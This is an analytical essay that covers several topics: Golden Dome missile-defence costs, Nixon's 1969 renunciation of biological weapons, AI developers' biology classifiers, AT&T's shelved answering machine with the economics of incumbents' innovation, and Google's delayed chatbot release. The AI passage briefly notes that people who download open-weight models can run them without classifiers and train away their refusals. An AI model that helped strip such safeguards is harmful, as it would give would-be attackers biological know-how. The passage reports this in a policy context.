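The treaty allowed either country to leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. This ended the ban on interceptors in space, which are now the most expensive part of President Donald Trump's planned national missile defence. Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion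 and be ready in about three years.

An interceptor in orbit can attack a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys, so one hit could stop many warheads. The cost of putting interceptors in orbit used to be a major obstacle. Defense News (2025) reports that, adjusted to 2025 dollars, older estimates for a space-based system range from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, with launches making up about 40% of the total. Those estimates assumed a launch cost of roughly $22,000 per kilogram. In 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, assumed $500 per kilogram, which it thinks the new generation of heavy rockets can achieve.

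Even at that price, CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system meeting the aims of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that cheaper rockets help little because launches now account for less than 5% of the cost of the space layer. The interceptors cost about $22 million each. They have only three to five minutes to reach a rising missile, so they must orbit low, and as they circle the Earth they are out of range most of the time. Air resistance also brings them down after about five years. CBO calculated that to engage ten missiles launched together, the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit at any time, and about 30,000 over 20 years.

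The space layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. With this design, an enemy that could launch ten more missiles at the same moment would force the United States to roughly double the constellation. Cheaper launches have considerably reduced the defender's cost disadvantage since the 1980s, but the defender still pays far more than any missile costs.

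*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that it would take 1,600 or more interceptors to counter a single modern solid-fuel missile, about twice CBO's ratio. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects such estimates. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers outside groups take the cost of an older system and multiply it. He puts the cost at $185 billion. CBO replies that the Pentagon must be planning something smaller or expecting to pay for part of it from other budgets.

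Better sensors could also help the defender, particularly against warheads that have already separated from their missiles. A radar that can recognise decoys forces the attacker to buy real warheads instead, and AI software that sorted radar signals well enough would do the same. Guetlein includes new sensing technology in plans for the later stage of Golden Dome. McNamara's engineers had similar hopes for Sprint, which could wait until the atmosphere had separated light decoys from heavy warheads, but McNamara expected attackers to keep inventing new decoys.

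Ground-based interceptors are also expensive. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports an official estimate that Next Generation Interceptors will cost an average of $498 million each, including development. Nitze's test concerns the cost of adding one more interceptor. The same estimate allows $2.3 billion for 21 operational interceptors, or about $110 million each, so firing two at a warhead would cost about $220 million.

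Golden Dome's effect on stability depends on what the Pentagon builds. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the hypothetical system it analysed with the forces they have now, but that they might add missiles anyway to be sure. A defence that can engage ten missiles at once would threaten Russia's deterrent only if an American first strike had already destroyed nearly all of Russia's nuclear forces, but it would be a greater threat to a country with a few dozen missiles.

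The declared aims have also narrowed. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was to stop attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). Protecting leaders could even be stabilising, because a government that expects to survive an attack has less need to rush its response.

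As of November 2026, the Pentagon aimed to have a first working version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and to finish it in 2035. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests in the competition to build space-based interceptors, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion for the 2027 fiscal year through a special budget procedure, but senators proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The senators also wanted an independent cost estimate. At a hearing described in Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026), Senator Angus King said that coverage of the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would go unprotected. These objections concern price and coverage, so if Congress shrinks Golden Dome, it will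 probably not be for fear of upsetting Russia or China.

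## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, although no treaty required it to. The main reason seems to have been that a country with nuclear missiles had little use for biological weapons. A scientist who pressed for the decision made the more unusual argument that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, so the United States would be better off if nobody developed one.

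### What the United States gave up

By the late 1960s the US Army had weapons based on five microbes and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. *Biological warfare*, a book review by the historian Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, describes large stocks of filled munitions and a programme that had succeeded after 25 years.

Officials at the time described a smaller programme. The minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) record Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telling colleagues that the country had no militarily significant quantities of lethal agents. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of the government's review, gives the programme's cost as $36.4 million a year, less than Walker's estimate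 for a single Pluto missile. National Security Council staff wrote that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the programme. Nixon therefore gave up a modest arsenal and the option of building a much larger one.

Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review on 30 April 1969 because he expected growing public criticism. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the year before, nerve gas from an army test had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah. That summer, the president's science advisers recommended that the country renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks.

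By late October, Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. When the full National Security Council met on 18 November, it spent most of its time on chemical weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. A week later Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, issued the formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. It limited research to defence, required the Pentagon to plan the disposal of the stocks and set up an annual review of the remaining programme.

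The United States could have reversed the decision fairly quickly. Ronald Spiers of the State Department estimated that it would take two to three years to go from research to production, starting from scratch. Others thought adapting commercial plants might save time in a war, though Vannoy expected the delivery system to be as hard to develop as the agents.

### Why a rich country might not want a cheap weapon

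Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government's arms control agency and was a friend of Kissinger's, made an unusual argument against biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory, in 1963 and asking why the army made anthrax there. A colonel answered that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson soon decided that this was a reason not to make it, because he thought the last thing the United States should want was a "super cheap strategic weapon" that anybody could have.

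Suppose that a nuclear force able to destroy an enemy's cities costs $10 billion, and a germ weapon that could kill as many people costs $100 million. Country A already has the nuclear force, which Country B cannot afford because it has only $200 million to spend. A would gain little from developing the germ weapon, since it can already destroy B's cities. If B then copied the weapon, it could threaten A's cities for the first time, and A would lose its advantage because of research it had funded itself.

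Meselson made this case in a paper he circulated privately that September, before Nixon decided. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Meselson (1969) wrote that germ weapons able to threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper to acquire than the corresponding nuclear weapons. He argued that American nuclear forces already deterred attack, so the country would lose nothing by giving up the option of using lethal germs first. "Our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them," he wrote. He added that if the new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, germs would still offer non-nuclear countries another way to threaten cities.

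The argument works only if American restraint has some influence on other governments. Meselson believed that many countries could develop germ weapons but that none of the non-nuclear ones had yet done so. He thought that American tests and a large factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, had made other governments less sure that nobody would use such weapons, and that a binding commitment would reassure them. This is plausible, but he could not show how much weight another government would give to an American promise.

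The weapon must also tempt B without being good enough for A to want it. Meselson told senators on 30 April 1969 that germs were "ridiculous weapons" for a nuclear power (*Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*). Nobody knew whether an anthrax bomb would work, and an attack would leave the victim's missiles intact and ready to fire back. But he said that poor or small countries without nuclear weapons might see advantages in germ weapons. An unreliable threat is worth more to a government that has no other. Meselson also thought that enough research could probably overcome one of the main technical obstacles. If so, the United States was safer while nobody knew how well the weapons worked, and its own research programme was making it less safe.

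### How far the argument shaped the decision

The argument is clearest in the interview, but documents from the time are better evidence of what persuaded people in 1969. Meselson was recalling events from more than 50 years earlier, and in the same interview he wrongly credited Ronald Reagan with proposing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The documents show that officials accepted his premises. At the meeting on 30 October, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that states with even a limited modern industrial base could obtain a crude capability, which "need not be expensive".

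However, officials relied on other reasons when they compared the options. In their ten-page summary for that meeting, the National Security Council staff mentioned low cost only as a characteristic of the weapons. The case against keeping them was that they had no clear military use. Nobody could predict their effects or confine them to the target. Days would pass before the United States detected an attack, and more days before a counterattack made anyone ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. The staff also judged the political consequences of a full capability "unacceptable".

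The Joint Chiefs' best reply came from Vannoy, who argued that if the superpowers later agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. He also argued that nobody could test defences without offensive weapons. Neither argument shows that the existing weapons were useful.

Nixon's public explanation didn't mention poorer countries either. In his announcement, reproduced in *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Meselson, Bunn and colleagues, 1970), he said that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The omission may not mean much, because saying on television that biological weapons were cheap for small countries would have advertised them. But the staff summary was top secret, so its writers had no such reason to leave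 the argument out.

Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. Wampler writes that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on this and other achievements that Nixon believed President Johnson could not have managed.

The United States had other weapons that did the job better, and keeping its biological weapons was becoming embarrassing. Much as with Pluto, this simple explanation is enough. Meselson's argument reached the man who ran the review and may have made the choice easier, but there is little sign that it decided the matter.

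Politics played an even larger part in the decision on toxins, whose status Nixon's announcement had left unclear. Chemists can make some toxins without living organisms, so the Joint Chiefs wanted to classify them as chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping for retaliation. Kissinger favoured banning toxins made by organisms and allowing those made by chemists. On 20 January, Meselson (1970) sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, urging the government to treat all toxins like biological weapons. His covering letter said that it would lose "nothing of important value" by doing so. He borrowed a question from a newspaper editorial about how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered to Nixon. In February 1970 Nixon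 renounced all toxins, however they were made.

### A treaty that nobody could check

The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, but the convention has no system of inspections.

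American officials understood this weakness from the start. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspections, the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether another country could produce such weapons. Kissinger added that inspectors who found a suspicious plant would still have to be very intrusive to learn whether its work was for attack or defence. Satellites helped little, since a germ factory could look like a pharmaceutical plant.

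The officials did not regard this as a reason to keep the weapons. William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen suggested that after a unilateral decision, the government could support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought. On this view, a rival who cheated would gain a weapon that American leaders considered nearly useless, and the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent.

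The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology organisation, to hide a network of weapons laboratories and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson had earlier thought this plausible, but in 1994 he and his colleagues published a study in *Science* showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme.

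Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. According to Wampler, Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Permitted defensive research could also look like weapons work. These suspicions may partly explain why the Soviet programme continued, but Biopreparat was operating before the hearings.

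American restraint clearly failed to produce Soviet restraint. Meselson's argument was mainly about poorer countries, though, where the outcome is less discouraging. Iraq and South Africa ran biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, but biological weapons did not become the usual deterrent of states without nuclear weapons. The technical difficulties he described may explain this just as well as any American example does. The United States also did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned about Biopreparat, but it gave up little by this restraint because it still relied on its nuclear weapons.

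Later attempts to add inspections failed, partly for commercial reasons. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected a draft protocol for monitoring the convention. It doubted that the system could detect cheating, and it wanted to protect defensive research and companies' confidential information. Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he thinks assumed, without asking its members, that inspections would harm them. He told Statecraft that Roy Vagelos of the drug company Merck said he would have welcomed inspectors in the factories, since the valuable secrets were in the research laboratories. Meselson and Vagelos spoke after the United States had left the negotiations.

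### Cheaper biology and public AI models

In 1969 officials worried about governments with some modern industry. Biotechnology has since become far cheaper. Reading a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today, and commercial suppliers make DNA to order for a small fraction of its 2001 price. The same progress helps defenders, who can now identify a new disease and design a vaccine much faster.

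Money was never the only barrier to biological attacks, because most would-be attackers also lack practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed to kill anyone with them, although it did kill people with nerve gas. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from someone who had the necessary skill, an experienced anthrax researcher at the army's defensive laboratory. A capable AI model could supply some of the advice that attackers would otherwise need from an expert.

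AI companies withhold some answers about biology from the public while selling the models that could give them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. It added classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous biological content. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 reroutes some biology requests to another model.

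This restraint resembles the American decision because the company gives up little that is useful to it. It earns almost nothing from people who want to start an epidemic, and it could face lawsuits and new regulation if one of them succeeded. The main drawback for the company is that the filters sometimes block legitimate biologists, who may switch to a competitor. Fear of misuse and self-protection are both reasons to use the filters, so we can't tell from the filters alone which matters more to the company.

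Filters also work only on models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and may be able to train away its refusals. OpenAI said it had removed some hazardous biological material from the training data for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, so that less of it could be extracted if someone removed these safeguards.

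## AT&T's shelved answering machine and the economics of replacing one's own product

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a working telephone answering machine. AT&T, the laboratory's parent company, ran the American telephone system as a monopoly and decided not to sell the machine. Its managers feared that people would make fewer calls if the person they called could record them. Economic theory suggests that protecting existing income becomes a much weaker reason to shelve a product once an outsider can afford to build the same thing.

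### The machine and the memoranda

The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had already patented a magnetic recorder in 1898 and, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), sold a version in the United States from 1903 for dictation and telephone messages. Bell Laboratories took up magnetic recording in 1930, and outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, pressed it to produce recorders. Hickman's machine used a narrow steel tape that could be erased and reused. It passed internal tests and limited field trials.

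The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the company's memoranda in the Bell archives and published a study of them in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a law review article on suppressed technologies, summarises his findings. Managers expected recording to discourage business negotiations by telephone, and they thought people with something illegal or immoral to discuss would stop calling. Wiretapping was legal then, so customers were already worried about privacy. AT&T also wanted to keep devices it did not control off its lines, and it knew that expanding into radio, film or television would bring more antitrust scrutiny.

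Clark attributed the decision to "ideological reasons", by which he meant the company's commitment to universal telephone service. That commitment is hard to separate from revenue, since both depended on people making calls. The fear of losing calls may also have been mistaken, because an answering machine takes calls that would otherwise go unanswered, and a message often leads to another call. AT&T could have tested this with larger trials, but it gave up commercial development instead.

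Clark wrote, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that AT&T also "actively discouraged its development and use by others". Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* adds that the company officially denounced the answering machine and acted against the use of other makers' machines.

AT&T's decision delayed magnetic answering machines by 19 years at most, since the first ones went on sale in the United States in 1953. During the Second World War, the US government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to develop magnetic recorders for the military, and a consumer market followed. Magnetic tape arrived from Germany after the war, according to Communications of the ACM. Air & Space Magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* reports that AT&T suppressed the invention for more than half a century, but only Hickman's work stayed hidden for roughly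 that long.

AT&T had a long record of innovation. Galambos (2011), in *Theodore N. Vail and the Role of Innovation in the Modern Bell System*, writes that this record seems to defy conventional theories of the firm. But the company shelved the answering machine because managers thought it threatened AT&T's main business.

### What a monopolist gains from replacing its own product

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. He compared a monopolist that invents a cheaper way to make its product with an inventor who licenses the same method to an industry of competing firms.

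Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and the number of units people buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist does best by charging $80, which sells 20 units for a profit of $400. If an invention then cuts the cost to $10, the monopolist does best by lowering its price to $55, which sells 45 units for a profit of $2,025. The invention is therefore worth $1,625 to the monopolist.

In a competitive industry, firms sell at their cost of $60 and make no profit. An inventor can charge them a royalty of $45 per unit, which brings the price to the same $55 and earns the inventor the whole $2,025. The monopolist gains $400 less from the invention because it was already earning $400 in profit, which the new profit replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect.

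A smaller invention that cuts the cost only to $50 would be worth $225 to the monopolist and $400 to the independent inventor. The difference is only $175, but the inventor's reward is almost 1.8 times the monopolist's, compared with about 1.25 times for the larger invention. Arrow proved that, in general, the gap grows as inventions get bigger until it equals the monopolist's old profit, while the ratio shrinks.

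In Arrow's theory, a monopolist still gains something from every invention and will develop one that costs little enough to develop. AT&T's managers feared that their product would reduce the company's total income. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that, contrary to Arrow's ranking, a monopolist can gain more than an outsider when the invention is a new product sold alongside the old one. The monopolist can set the two prices together, while an outsider's product has to compete with the old one.

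Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. When others can invent too, the monopolist has to consider what it will earn if one of them brings out the product first.

### How the cost to outsiders decides the matter

Suppose an incumbent expects its existing product to earn 100 in present value (future income discounted to today's value). Adding a new product would raise that to 130. If an outsider launched the new product instead, the outsider would earn 60 and the incumbent's earnings would fall to 40. Whoever launches first keeps the other out, perhaps because of a patent. The table shows what happens at three development costs, which are the same for both firms.

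| Development cost | Incumbent's net gain if there is no threat of entry | Outsider's net gain from entering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 − 80 = −50 | 60 − 80 = −20 | Nobody builds it |
| 50 | 30 − 50 = −20 | 60 − 50 = 10 | The incumbent builds it to keep the outsider out |
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 | The incumbent builds it unprompted |

If the product costs 50 to build, the incumbent would rather that nobody built it. But it can see that the outsider will, so it earns 40 if it waits and 130, before the cost of building, if it moves first. Moving first therefore earns it an extra 90 for an outlay of 50.

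The incumbent shelves the product only while development would cost an outsider more than 60. If that cost falls from 61 to 59, the incumbent rushes the product out instead, even if its own costs, customers and opinion of the product are unchanged. The incumbent's own costs matter less. If it could finish the product for 50 but an outsider would have to spend 80, it could safely shelve it.

To represent AT&T's fears, suppose that a new product would reduce the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 90. The incumbent would then refuse to launch the product even if it were already developed. But if an outsider were about to enter the market, the incumbent would launch, because it would earn 90 by launching and only 40 otherwise. AT&T could avoid this choice because it controlled what people attached to its lines. Google also kept a chatbot from the public while it earned most of its income from search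 advertising, but it had no such control over its rivals.

Fluorescent lighting followed the pattern more closely. Saunders and Levine report that the basic technology was widely known in the 1920s, but General Electric and Westinghouse wanted to saturate the market for ordinary bulbs first. Electric utilities also pressed for delay because they expected efficient lamps to reduce demand for electricity. In 1938 a new competitor, Sylvania, successfully introduced fluorescent lamps, and the two incumbents released theirs the same year.

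### Whether incumbents or outsiders should move first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out the general argument for pre-emption in 1982. A firm that owns both products usually earns more than two competing firms earn together, as in the example, where it earns 130 and they earn 60 and 40. The incumbent therefore has more to lose from an outsider's success than the outsider has to gain, so it should be willing to outspend the outsider. Gilbert and Newbery expected monopolies to persist for this reason, whereas Arrow's reasoning implies that outsiders will tend to replace monopolists.

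An incumbent can also keep a rival out by patenting a product and never releasing it, a result Norbäck et al. (2020) credit to Gilbert and Newbery. Suppose that inventing and patenting the product costs 20 and bringing it to market costs another 35. An outsider would spend 55 to earn 60. The incumbent, which already earns 100, can block the outsider by spending 20 on the patent. It then shelves the product, because launching it would cost 35 and add only 30. Shelving leaves the incumbent with 80, compared with 75 if it launched. An incumbent may therefore withhold a product even when it is cheap to develop, if the law keeps outsiders out.

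Other economists soon questioned how often pre-emption would happen. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had treated invention as certain. If nobody knows when a project will succeed, the incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until one does, so it has less reason to hurry. She found that the challenger invests more than the incumbent when the winner takes a large enough share of the market.

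Salant (1982) raised another objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showing that if firms can sell patents, the outsider will win the race whenever it is better at research. It can then sell the patent to the incumbent, which values it more.

The replacement effect is weaker when the incumbent cannot prevent its product from becoming obsolete. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, argues that if outside research will make the product obsolete at the same rate whatever its owner does, the owner has no reason to hold back. Gilbert later seems to have given the replacement effect more weight. In slides published by ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, he answered "probably yes" when asked whether there should be a presumption that monopoly harms innovation.

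### Firms misled by their best customers

These theories all assume that managers know roughly what a new product is worth. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good managers often get this wrong because they listen to their customers. He based this on the specifications of every hard disk drive sold between 1975 and 1994.

Established disk-drive makers led the industry in every improvement their existing customers wanted, including some that took more than $50 million and eight years to develop. But they repeatedly fell behind when someone introduced a smaller drive, even though these were usually simple products made from standard parts. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. Minicomputer makers had no use for it, but it was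 lighter and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the new desktop computers. The small drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew, and within a few years they took over the minicomputer market too. Two-thirds of the firms making 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and all the 14-inch makers eventually left the industry.

Seagate had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch disk drive in early 1985. It showed them to its desktop-computer customers, who wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, but the new drives held only 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate cancelled the programme. Conner Peripherals, a new company, started selling 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mostly for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. By the time Seagate began shipping its own in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

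Christensen doubted that Seagate delayed its small drives for fear of replacing its own products. Portable computers were a new market, so selling small drives there early would have taken few sales from Seagate's existing drives. By waiting until small drives were good enough for desktops, Seagate ensured that its own small drives would compete with its older products. Christensen called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

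On Christensen's theory, an incumbent may shelve a valuable product without believing that it is giving anything up. A later release would then show that managers had changed their minds about the market, not that an earlier excuse for withholding the product no longer applied. However, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have seldom tested the theory and that Christensen's original work relied mainly on disk drives.

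### Measuring the replacement effect in disk drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studied the same industry and estimated that the replacement effect could explain at least 57% of incumbents' lag behind new firms in adopting 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998.

Igami (2013), an earlier version of the paper that put the figure at 51%, explains the method. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between old and new drives, and from this worked out what firms earned with different numbers of competitors. He then estimated the development costs that best explained when firms had adopted the new drives, entered the industry or left it. With these estimates, he could simulate the industry with one motive removed at a time.

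To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. This cut the gap roughly in half. Removing pre-emption made the gap 59% larger, so fear of rivals had been pushing incumbents to move sooner. Incumbents also had lower costs than new firms and would have been much slower without this advantage. But part of the new firms' higher cost was the cost of entering the industry, so they may have been just as good at developing the drives.

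The simulations also show a limit to pre-emption. An incumbent's yearly chance of adopting the new drives rose to 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then dropped to about 1%. By then a dozen firms were making them, and joining them was no longer worth the cost. An incumbent that waits too long can therefore give up on a new product for good once rivals arrive.

Igami's result does not settle the disagreement with Christensen, because he assumed that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop, which rules out the misjudgement that Christensen blamed. He also studied only desktop computers, where old and new drives competed directly, and left out the portable computers that gave Conner its start. His study shows that the replacement effect could produce much of the observed delay even if no firm misread the market, but some of the delay he attributes to that effect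 may have been due to misjudgement.

### Buying a rival's project and shelving it

An incumbent can also buy the outsider's project and shut it down. In the example with a development cost of 50, the outsider expects a profit of 10, so it should accept an offer slightly above that. After paying this from its 100, the incumbent would have almost 90 left, compared with 80 if it built the product itself.

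Buying out outsiders works only if there are few of them and development is expensive. Buying out three at 10 each would leave the incumbent with 70, less than it would have if it built the product. If development cost 20, a single outsider would expect a profit of 40 and ask at least that much for its project. Buying it would leave the incumbent with at most 60, compared with 110 from building the product.

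Saunders and Levine describe a purchase that may have had this purpose. Johnson & Johnson bought StimTech, a small company with an electrical device for relieving pain, and promised to market it. Johnson & Johnson then froze StimTech's hiring, capped its research spending and cut its inventory, which stopped sales from growing. StimTech's founders accused Johnson & Johnson of doing this to protect its pain medicines. The court dismissed their antitrust claim because they had sold the company and were no longer competitors, so it did not have to decide Johnson & Johnson's motive.

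The obvious objection to such stories is that most shelved projects are unpromising. Saunders and Levine found some 40 documented cases of apparent suppression but did not judge whether the technologies were better than what people already used. Weeds (1999), in *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing*, showed that uncertain costs and demand can also give a firm good reason to patent an invention and leave it unused for a while, without meaning to block anyone.

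Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tested this objection using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. They compared projects bought by companies that already had a drug treating the same condition in the same way with projects bought by companies that did not. The projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were about 23% less likely to continue in development. If firms dropped projects only because they were unpromising, the two groups should have fared about equally well.

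The difference was greatest when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patents, which is when a new rival would cost it most. This suggests that buyers with a similar drug weren't just better at recognising weak projects. The overlapping purchases also tended to fall just below the size at which companies had to notify the US antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end a competing project. That is a substantial number of drugs, but most of the purchases had some other purpose.

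Statistics like these cannot show why a firm shelved a particular product. AT&T's machine had passed its trials, and the company discussed the danger to its telephone business in the memoranda. But a steel-tape recorder might have been too expensive for most households in the middle of the Depression, so AT&T may have given up less than the later popularity of answering machines suggests.

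## Google's unreleased chatbot and OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Google had a capable chatbot by early 2020 but did not open one to the general public until 2023, after its rival OpenAI had released ChatGPT. OpenAI had a tool for identifying ChatGPT's writing by about mid-2023 but began marking text only in late 2026, when European law required it. Both companies cited safety or fairness, and both had customers to lose. Competition led Google to release a chatbot, but it probably made OpenAI wait longer to mark ChatGPT's text.

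### From Meena to Bard

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google introduced it as Meena in a paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Human judges gave Meena 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for people. Google said at the time that it was not offering a public demonstration because of problems with safety and bias.

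The fullest account of Google's internal decisions is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023. Meena's developers wanted to let some outsiders use it, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team then gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design that ChatGPT also uses, joined the project. He and De Freitas tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives again decided against a public demonstration.

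In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google hoped to use the technology in Assistant, Search and its office software, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character, a chatbot company. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

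Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, said the company dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. That August, Google let consumers try a limited version through its AI Test Kitchen app, according to a press report on the blog Kowatek.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, more than three years after the Meena paper but less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

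### Errors, costs and advertising

Google's leaders mostly cited errors as their reason for not releasing the chatbot. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its lead. According to Gizmodo, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, whereas a start-up had little to lose.

They had some grounds for this. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a similar writing assistant at Google and did not find it very useful, according to Fortune (2023). When Google's publicity for Bard turned out to contain a mistake about a space telescope, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

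Fear of errors is a good reason to keep a chatbot off the front page of a search engine, but a weaker reason to refuse access to outside researchers, who could have helped find the errors. Google eventually ran that kind of limited trial with AI Test Kitchen, about two years after the developers had asked for one.

Cost would have mattered in a full launch. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Morgan Stanley estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, at a cost of about a fifth of a cent each. Google's search revenue that year was $162 billion, or about 5 cents per search. At ten times the cost, Google would have spent about 2 cents per search, more than a third of its revenue, but still made a profit. A trial with a few thousand users would have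 cost almost nothing by comparison, so cost does not explain the early refusals either.

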